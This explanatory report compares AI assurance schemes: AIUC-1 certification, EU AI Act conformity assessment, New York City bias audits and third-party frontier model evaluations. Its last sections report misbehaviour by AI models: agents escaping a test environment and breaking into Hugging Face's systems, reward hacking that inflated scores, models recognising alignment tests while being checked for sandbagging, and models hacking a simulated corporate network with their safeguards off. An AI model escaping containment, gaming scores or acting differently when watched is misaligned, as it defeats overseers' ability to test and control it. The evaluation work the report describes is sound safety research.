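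AI services often add another layer of suppliers. A company that sells a legal assistant may send its customers' questions to a model run by a second company on machines owned by a third. Reports on the second and third companies don't show how the first one handles the questions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advise auditors to check whether a customer's assurance policy clearly maps the cloud provider's responsibilities. If the policy leaves some out, each company may assume that another is looking after the data.

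### What AIUC-1 adds

AIUC-1 belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls cover risks that SOC 2 leaves out, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read.

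AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, its comments to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), gives the example of an agent that attempts a refund it has no authority to make, or uses the wrong payment tool. An assessor would look at the settings that determine which tools the agent can use (control D003.1), the limits on its transactions (D003.2) and the records of its actions (D003.3). The company may also require a person to approve sensitive actions (D003.4). Under a separate control, D004.1, testers try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its intended scope.

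The tests apply to an agent as a company has set it up. AIUC argues that testing only the underlying model can't establish whether a deployment is under proper control. This seems right, because a model that occasionally misreads a request may do little harm when it only drafts replies but could quickly lose money with access to a payment system. AIUC wants the assessment to include the agent's instructions, tools, permissions and memory, and the points at which people approve its actions. For reconstructing incidents, it prefers records of what the agent did over the model's displayed reasoning, because that reasoning may not match the steps the model actually took.

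As Sensiba describes the AIUC-1 process, testers first check the agent for hallucinations (made-up answers), prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and data leaks, and the company fixes the weaknesses they find. Sensiba then gathers the technical, legal and operational evidence, assesses it against the requirements and sends an audit report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. BSI also offers an audit of the operational controls for the scheme (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Because companies can fix problems before certification, a customer can't tell from the certificate how the agent did when it was first tested.

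AIUC retests certified agents every quarter between annual audits. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists third-party tests for harmful and out-of-scope outputs every three months among the requirements. This is much more frequent than the yearly audits for an ISO certificate and suits products that change often. But a company could replace the model the day after a retest. In its comments to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess a system after material changes to its model, instructions, tools, permissions or data sources. It recommends retesting only the affected parts if the institution can show that the rest is unaffected. A customer can ask whether the seller of a certified agent does this too. Zeltser advises buyers to request evidence from the latest quarterly retest, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

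In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced an AIUC-1 certification for aIQ Capture, one of its AI platforms, after more than 900 technical tests. The certification doesn't cover the rest of KPMG's AI. It is hard to derive a failure rate from the number of tests. If the 900 tests were a random sample of what the platform will face, and it passed every one, the calculation above would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.3%. But testers choose prompts to explore particular weaknesses, and attackers look for weaknesses the testers missed. The tests are evidence that the platform withstood the attacks tried, in the configuration tested.

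Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy AIUC-1 requirements in the safety and society domains, where assessors have to use more judgement. Someone who wants to know whether an agent could help with serious misuse should therefore ask what testing supports the certificate in those two domains.

### AIUC's commercial interest

AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, sells insurance for AI agents and decides which firms may act as auditors. When Schellman (2026) announced that it had become the first auditor, it used "accredited" in the headline and "authorized" in the text. "Authorized" is clearer because, as Zeltser points out, AIUC approves its auditors on its own authority and not on that of an external accreditation body.

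Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also cites Zack Korman, who has argued that AIUC's combination of roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC earns more if more companies obtain certificates, and difficult tests could deter them.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This argument is reasonable, and most certifiers have no comparable stake in being right. But it applies only to agents AIUC insures and harms the policy covers. If an agent gave a member of the public bad advice and nobody made a claim, AIUC would lose nothing. AIUC is independent of the companies it certifies, but its impartiality is harder to judge, and a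 few years of published results and claims would help.

The company seeking certification has an interest too, and it chooses both its auditor and which agent to certify. Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports, and the allegations against the compliance start-up Delve raise the same concern. According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", although AIUC proposed to the Financial Stability Board that it mean, roughly, software that pursues a goal set from outside and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. A buyer should check that the scope names the agent and its tools, model versions and data flows. If the scope lists only "the agent", the certificate may not cover the product on offer.

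Buyers can now look for certified providers in a public registry, to which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 in June.

### The joint offering with the AICPA

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It was still a pilot when the Journal of Accountancy covered it, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

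The combination makes sense because an accountant can examine whether a company controls access to its systems, and the AIUC-1 tests can show whether an outsider can talk the company's agent into misusing its access. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the offering a promising step but adds that better methods can't guarantee credible results without competent, independent assessors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of work, so the caution is more persuasive than the praise. AIUC also still has an interest in selling certificates and insurance, even with the AICPA involved.

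Desai warns that customers might mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement. This could also happen when a company provides both a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate, which it can already obtain separately. The report might describe the company's main platform over the past year, while the certificate names a single agent that runs somewhere else. A customer who receives both should check that the certified agent runs on the system in the SOC 2 report.

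## Assessments the law requires for particular uses: the EU AI Act and New York City's bias audits

The certificates and reports in the previous sections are voluntary, although a large customer may insist on seeing them. For some uses of AI, the law requires an assessment. The European Union's AI Act requires one for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants, but those rules don't apply until December 2027. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have such software audited for bias.

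The two laws can treat the same tool differently, for example software that ranks CVs. In the EU, the company that sells the software will have to check it against a long list of requirements, but can do this without an outside auditor. An employer that uses the software in New York City may need an independent auditor, but the auditor only has to work out how often the software favours some groups over others.

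### Which systems count as high-risk

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the 2024 AI Act in July 2026. It changed some of the rules and postponed the main dates, so guides written before then are out of date. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's working copy, shows the text of the Act with the changes marked.

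A system can be high-risk under the Act if it is a product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of a product, and needs a third-party assessment under an EU product law listed in Annex I. It can also be high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections.

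The Act places most of the duties on the provider, the company that develops a system (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name. A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, even though the use appears in Annex III. It doesn't need anyone outside the company to agree before the system goes on sale, but it has to document its reasons, show them to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database.

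High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils those requirements. As in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, this definition doesn't require an outside assessor.

### Who carries out the assessment under Article 43

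Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the uses in Annex III, although press accounts often describe the assessment as external. Biometrics is the only one of the annex's eight areas in which the provider may need a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out assessments.

Biometrics here means remote identification (such as finding a face in a crowd), sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and recognising emotions. Software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, like the face unlock on a phone, doesn't count as remote identification. If the provider of a biometric system has applied harmonised standards, it can either assess the system itself under Annex VI or go to a notified body under Annex VII. Harmonised standards are European technical standards whose references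 the EU has published in its Official Journal. A provider must use a notified body if it hasn't applied these standards or has applied only part of one, or if the standards don't exist and the European Commission hasn't issued "common specifications" to fill the gap.

For the other seven areas, the provider follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI, which "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (European Commission, *Article 43*). These areas cover 22 of the 25 uses listed in Annex III, including ranking job applicants, setting credit scores, marking exams, assessing asylum applications, and helping judges interpret the law. Providers may hire an outside assessor, but the Act doesn't require it.

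The Commission can extend the notified body procedure to these areas later, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

| System | Who assesses it | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system, harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
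| Biometric system, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| System for a use in one of the other seven areas | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a product under the laws in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product law requires | 2 August 2028 |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use a biometric system that goes through the Annex VII procedure, a public market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

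### What a provider checks when it assesses itself

Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also checks that the documentation matches how the system was designed and developed and how the provider plans to monitor it after sale.

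For the CV-ranking software, the documentation would include where the training data came from, how people can oversee the rankings, how accurate the software is for different groups of applicants, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A provider that does this honestly will learn a lot about its product. But the provider also decides whether its own documents are good enough, and it wants to sell the software.

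Self-assessment is common in European product law, and the provider remains legally responsible for the result. Authorities can later investigate and demand the documents. This gives the provider a reason to be careful, but a customer can't treat the assessment as an independent opinion.

### What a notified body examines

Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of the particular AI system. The provider chooses which body to apply to and declares that it hasn't lodged the same application with another, which makes it harder to try several assessors at once and keep the most lenient.

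Where relevant, the provider must give the notified body full access to the training, validation and testing data the body needs for its assessment. The body can ask for more evidence or more tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own. It can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only if it needs this to assess conformity and has exhausted all other reasonable means. By comparison, a company can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without showing the auditors its source code.

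If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system, states the conclusions and lists any conditions. The certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III use and up to five for a product under Annex I, and the body audits periodically during that time. If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If it fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

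Notified bodies must report refusals to the national authority and to one another, so a provider that is refused by one can't easily hide it from the next. The provider's customers won't necessarily find out.

The bodies must be independent of the provider and its competitors. They may not take part in designing or selling high-risk systems, or offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement. A body applying for designation submits an accreditation certificate or, if it has none, other evidence of its competence. Other member states and the Commission then have two weeks to object if the body submitted a certificate, or two months if it submitted other evidence.

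Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first group excludes AI in Annex I products and a few other uses. If a system under the AI Office's supervision needs a third-party assessment, the Office is responsible for it, and the Commission must entrust the work to a notified body acting on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays the body directly. This rule could cover a developer that sold an emotion recognition tool based on its own chatbot model.

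### AI inside products that already have their own law

Section A of Annex I now lists eleven product laws, including those for toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Providers of high-risk AI covered by one of these laws follow that law's assessment procedure, which then includes the AI Act's requirements. The product law's procedure takes precedence even if the system also falls under Annex III.

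The European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of a safety component in 2026. The definition still covers software intended to stop lift doors from closing on someone, but no longer covers software that only reduces waiting times for a lift, unless its failure would endanger people.

The amendment also clarifies that a high-risk AI component doesn't by itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body. Some product laws, including the EU's law on toys, let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can still do this, but only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until these exist, a company that puts high-risk AI in a toy would be unable to assess the toy itself.

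Many notified bodies already work under the product laws. The amendment lets them assess AI temporarily if the authorities have checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This arrangement relies heavily on the earlier check, because a body that knows medical devices well might have little experience of machine learning.

Section A no longer lists machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A factory robot with high-risk AI will therefore be assessed under the machinery rules, so its documents probably won't follow the AI Act's procedure.

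### The declaration of conformity and the CE marking

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration must identify the system and the provider, state that the system conforms to the Act, name any harmonised standards used, and state that it is issued under the provider's "sole responsibility". If a notified body took part, the declaration also gives the body's name and number and identifies the procedure and the certificate. The provider must keep the declaration available to the authorities for ten years.

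The EU declaration of conformity is a first-party declaration, even when a notified body has examined the system. The notified body's certificate is the third-party attestation, so a careful reader asks for both documents.

The provider also affixes the CE marking, the two letters also seen on toys and electrical goods, to indicate that the system conforms to the Act and any other EU law that requires the marking. Software can carry a digital version. No public authority has to approve a system before the provider applies the marking, though shoppers may take it for a sign of official approval.

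If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the letters CE. CE without a number therefore normally means that the provider assessed the system alone. Each notified body has a single number for all the EU laws it works under, so the number on a medical device doesn't show whether the body is designated for the type of AI inside. The Commission must publish a list of the bodies designated under the AI Act and the activities each may carry out, so a reader can look the number up.

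Providers of most Annex III systems must also register them in the EU database before putting them on the market, with a copy of the declaration and the details of any notified body's certificate. A customer can see from the entry who did the assessment. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control are listed in a non-public section, and member states register critical infrastructure systems nationally.

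### When a change requires a new assessment

The Act requires a new assessment if an AI system undergoes a "substantial modification" after it goes on sale. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it affects whether the system meets the requirements. A change to the intended purpose for which the system was assessed also counts.

Suppose the provider of the CV-ranking software retrains it every month on recent applications. If the original documentation describes this retraining and its expected effects on performance, the updates don't count as substantial modifications. If the provider replaces the underlying model without having planned for it, and the new model is much less accurate for older applicants, the provider probably needs a new assessment. It would also need one if it started selling the software to predict which employees will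 resign, because that is a new purpose.

If a notified body assessed the system, the provider has to report any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough. A provider that assesses itself makes this decision alone. In either case, a customer can check whether the declaration still fits the product by comparing the version in the documentation with the version now on sale.

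### What applies in December 2026

The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026), and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027). The EU did not postpone Article 43, which covers conformity assessment, but it did postpone the requirements and the providers' duties, so no provider has to carry out the assessment yet. In December 2026, a CE marking on a medical device with AI refers to the medical device law and any other product law that applies. If a company claims that its system is "AI Act certified", a customer should ask who certified it and against what.

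A provider that lawfully placed at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling units of the same design without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The lack of a CE marking on CV-ranking software in 2028 therefore doesn't prove that the provider has broken the law.

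The EU postponed the rules partly because the harmonised standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed this deadline and then a second one in August 2025.

The first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide high-risk AI. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had published the standard's reference, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The other standards were still in development that month. Authorities presume that a system meets the Act's requirements to the extent that it conforms to harmonised standards covering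 them. A certificate against ISO/IEC 42001 does not create this presumption.

The missing standards matter most for biometrics. EN 18286 covers how a provider runs its organisation, but a provider can choose self-assessment only if there are also standards for the system itself, on matters such as data and accuracy. If the rules applied today, every provider of a high-risk biometric system would need a notified body, unless the Commission had issued common specifications. Publishing the remaining standards could therefore reduce the number of external assessments.

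The standards will also settle much of what the Act leaves vague, such as how a provider should measure accuracy, so it matters who writes them and how. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in late November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to ensure that the standards organisations work more openly.

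Notified bodies have been able to seek designation since August 2025, but the European Parliament and Council acknowledge in the amendment that member states were slow to set up the system. The amendment adds a list of codes that define what each body may assess. One set of codes covers the product law or biometric use, and another covers the technology, with separate entries for text data, images and generative AI. AI agents come under "emerging AI technologies", so a body designated for software that processes images would need a further code before it could assess an agent.

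### General-purpose models carry no CE marking

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, do not themselves undergo conformity assessment or carry CE marking under the AI Act. These requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning systems with a particular intended use or a role in a regulated product. The Act sets out duties for developers of general-purpose models in a separate chapter, and following the EU's code of practice for these developers gives no presumption of conformity.

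CE marking therefore doesn't apply to a developer's model, and the developer's documentation shouldn't suggest that a marking is on the way. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on the model may have to assess the tool and affix the marking. Both would cover the tool only for its intended purpose, and not the model's other uses. Those might include drafting emails, writing code and answering medical questions, which the company has no reason to test.

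### What New York City's Local Law 144 covers

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool". The term covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation about a candidate. Such software counts only if its output substantially assists or replaces human judgement in choosing whom to hire or promote.

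The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has interpreted that last condition narrowly. Under its rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence, including a person's judgement. If a recruiter treats a software score as one of several equally weighted factors, the law doesn't apply. Outsiders can't usually see how much weight a recruiter gives a score, so the employer largely decides whether it falls under the law.

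An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor carry out a bias audit no more than a year before using it. The auditor must be able to exercise objective and impartial judgement, and can't have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the employer or the tool's seller, or have a financial interest in either. The auditor doesn't need accreditation, a licence or a qualification in statistics. The company that wants a good result can pay the auditor, as with most of the other attestations described so far.

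The employer then has to publish a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, the rates at which the tool selected or scored them, and the impact ratios. It must also give the date it started using the tool, and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the audits must be independent and yearly, and violations carry civil penalties.

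The same CV-ranking software would therefore produce very different evidence under the two laws:

| Question | EU self-assessment | New York bias audit |
|---|---|---|
| What object? | The system, its documentation and the provider's quality management | The tool's results for groups of candidates |
| Which criteria? | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | A method of calculation, with no required result |
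| Who does it? | The provider | An independent auditor |
| What evidence can the public see? | The declaration and the entry in the EU database | A summary with numbers and ratios |
| What date or version? | Until a substantial modification | No more than a year before use |

### Working out an impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates that the tool selects, for instance to be interviewed. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

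Suppose the tool selects 120 of 400 men and 63 of 300 women:

Selection rate for men = 120 / 400 = 30%

Selection rate for women = 63 / 300 = 21%

Impact ratio for women = 21% / 30% = 0.70

Women are selected 70% as often as men. The ratio for men is 1.00, because they are the most selected group.

The auditor has to calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal a gap that the separate categories hide. In this invented example, the tool assesses 100 people in each group:

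| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 20 | 20% | 0.50 |
| White women | 20 | 20% | 0.50 |
| Black women | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |

Men and women each have a selection rate of 30%, and so do Black and white candidates. An audit that examined sex and race separately would report ratios of 1.00, even though the tool selects Black men and white women half as often as Black women and white men.

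When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This comparison can miss differences near the top. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of candidates, men and women could be equally likely to score above the median while nearly all the interviews go to men.

### What the ratio cannot show

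Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. It doesn't use the "four-fifths rule" from the 1978 US federal guidelines, which treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a ratio of even 0.30, as long as the employer publishes the result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Without a pass mark, the bias audit is closer to an evaluation than to an attestation, and "we passed our bias audit" means little unless the company says what it counted as passing.

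The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool is valid, meaning whether it picks people who will do the job well. Software that chose candidates at random would be useless, but with enough applicants its ratios would be close to 1.00. A low ratio doesn't show why the tool selected fewer women. The tool might penalise career breaks, or the women who applied for that job might on average have had less of the required experience. To find out, an auditor would have to examine the candidates' qualifications and how the tool works.

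Disability and age are not among the required categories. A video interview tool could give low scores to people who stammer, or a CV tool could favour recent graduates, and neither would show up in the ratios.

Sample size also matters. With 700 applicants, as in the example above, a gap as large as that between 30% and 21% would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred if the tool treated men and women alike. If 12 of 40 men and 6 of 30 women were selected, the ratio would be about the same (0.67), but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in three. Readers can check this because the published summary includes the number of people in each group. The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, which is statistically sensible but gives the smallest groups the least information.

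The data may not come from the employer that publishes the audit. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on an audit based on other employers' records, and the auditor can use test data when there are too few records. A ratio for the tool's customers as a whole may tell a job applicant little about the employer they applied to.

### Whether employers comply

For *Null Compliance* (2024), the first large study of compliance, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents a job seeker should be able to find. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

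The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have concluded that the definition didn't cover their tools because their recruiters' judgement carried enough weight. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell an employer with no duty to publish from one that is ignoring the law. The study is more than two years old, and it measured what employers posted, not how many used the tools.

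In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, compared with one found by the city's department. The numbers don't give a rate of law-breaking, because the violations were only potential and one company could account for several. They do suggest that the department's reviews missed problems that other reviewers could find.

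The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. Complaints are unlikely to solve this, because applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain.

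DCI Consulting reports that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and that the city promised improvements. In January 2026 DLA Piper, which advises employers, warned readers to expect stricter enforcement. Repeating the Comptroller's review would help show whether the department now finds more of the violations, but the review would still cover only companies someone had chosen to examine. To estimate how many employers evade the law, researchers would also need to know which employers use the tools, perhaps from the software sellers' customer lists.

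The employer must obtain the bias audit, so the developer of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't need one just because some recruiters use its product. A recruiter who asks the chatbot to rank applicants and follows its ranking may well need one. The developer can state in its documentation that it has not commissioned a bias audit for hiring, so that the recruiter doesn't assume one already exists.

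## Outside tests of advanced models

Some outside bodies test advanced models to find out, for example, whether a model can break into a company's network or whether it deceives the people it works for. Developers often cite the results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. These tests differ from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which doesn't show that anyone tested a model, and from a New York bias audit, which covers only how a hiring tool treats different groups.

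*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines third-party evaluation as an assessment of a model's capabilities, safety or security by an organisation other than the developer. It distinguishes this from conformity assessment, which checks a deployed system against the requirements of a particular sector. A third-party evaluation therefore doesn't normally lead to an attestation.

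### Who does the testing

The non-profit METR measures what AI agents can do on a computer without help. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Irregular specialises in cybersecurity.

Governments test models too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a government department, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the US government gave the center a narrower focus on national security.

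In its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, gives three reasons to bring in outsiders. They can confirm the developer's own results, use independent methods, and supply expertise the developer lacks.

Developers still run most of the tests reported in their system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards and finds that 68% were internal. The same few outside bodies appear across different developers' cards, and some receive funding from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Readers of a system card therefore need to check who ran each test.

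### From agreement to publication

Outside evaluators cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's help, which gives the developer a strong position in negotiating terms. The developer decides which version to share and when. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees, because they hold the data, logs and access that a test requires.

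According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside tests so far have taken place before release and through an external interface, where the evaluator sends the model requests and sees its output. In *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI asks for more access, including a version of the model trained only to be helpful, a way to turn safeguards on and off, and the ability to train the model further. A model that refuses to attack a network might still be able to do it, and testers can only find out if they get past the refusal.

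Developers worry about leaks, so METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers working on that evaluation see the model's output, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

Evaluators may bring their own tests, but the developer sometimes supplies part of the material. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), AISI used malicious queries provided by OpenAI to test the safeguards of GPT-5.5. OpenAI also advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks those who measure capabilities to include a run with Codex, its coding agent. This is sensible, since a tester who sets up a model badly will underestimate it, but it also gives the developer some influence over a test meant to check the developer's claims.

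The developer may see the findings before the public does, and may have some control over what is published. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and could read the models' reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's posts.

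Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed somewhat freer terms in September 2026. Under his proposal, which Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators at Anthropic would have the right to publish. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects politics and commerce to decide what gets redacted. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because they couldn't judge whether a redacted paragraph was really sensitive.

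Developers can tightly restrict outside investigators even after a serious incident. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information.

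Once a model is public, an evaluator can test it without the developer's involvement. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports and labels 12 of them "partnership". The other three, on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, had "no company involvement". Anyone can download those models, so METR needed no permission, but it also had no help from people who knew how they were made. METR takes no payment for this work, although developers have given it access and free use of their models.

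### What a score depends on

An agent's score depends on both the model and the software around it, which OpenAI calls the harness. The harness includes the tools the model can use, the way it keeps track of a long task, and what happens after a mistake. The score also depends on the budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. In one AISI test of hacking skills, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the upper limit. A low score therefore shows that the model failed with that harness and budget, but it might have succeeded with a better harness or a larger budget.

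Scores can also be too high. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. When people reviewed the runs, they found that some of the successes were reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

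Another problem with tests of how a model tends to behave is that the model may detect them. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, if it had reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but Apollo found clear signs in its reasoning that it had recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples and none of the control samples. Its good behaviour might not carry over to a situation that it did not recognise as a test.

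Krywko describes related work by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, which gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Some older models mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, but newer ones don't, so testers can no longer spot the effect by reading that reasoning. The effect is less of a worry for a test of hacking skills, because a model has to actually break into a network to pass.

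### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the results of its hardest test of hacking skills so far. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The designers tried to leave no weak path for the models to find, unlike in earlier AISI ranges.

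Each model started on an attacker's computer, with a connection to the network but no login for the company's domains. It was given only its goal, which was to take control of the research systems by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can use to log in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

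The five questions from the first section have clear answers here:

| Question | Zero Energy test |
|---|---|
| What object? | Three OpenAI models, including a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards off |
| Which criteria? | Whether the model could take over the research systems, with no standard for what is safe to release |
| Who did it? | AISI, a government body |
| What access and evidence? | Repeated unaided runs on a network that AISI controlled |
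| What date or version? | 10 to 13 November 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra |

The result shows that both Astra models can find and carry out an attack on a hardened network without human help. One success would have been enough to show this, and the repeated runs show that it wasn't a fluke. The arithmetic is the same as for the 25 clean samples in a SOC 2 examination. If *p* is GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs is *p*^12. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 0.78, so the true rate is probably at least 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is weaker evidence, because a better harness or a bigger budget might have changed the outcome.

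*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limits of the test that AISI reported, several of which made the attack easier. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team watching for intruders and no person or AI to respond to an attack. A real security team might notice an intruder within 15 hours and cut off its access. AISI had also turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates.

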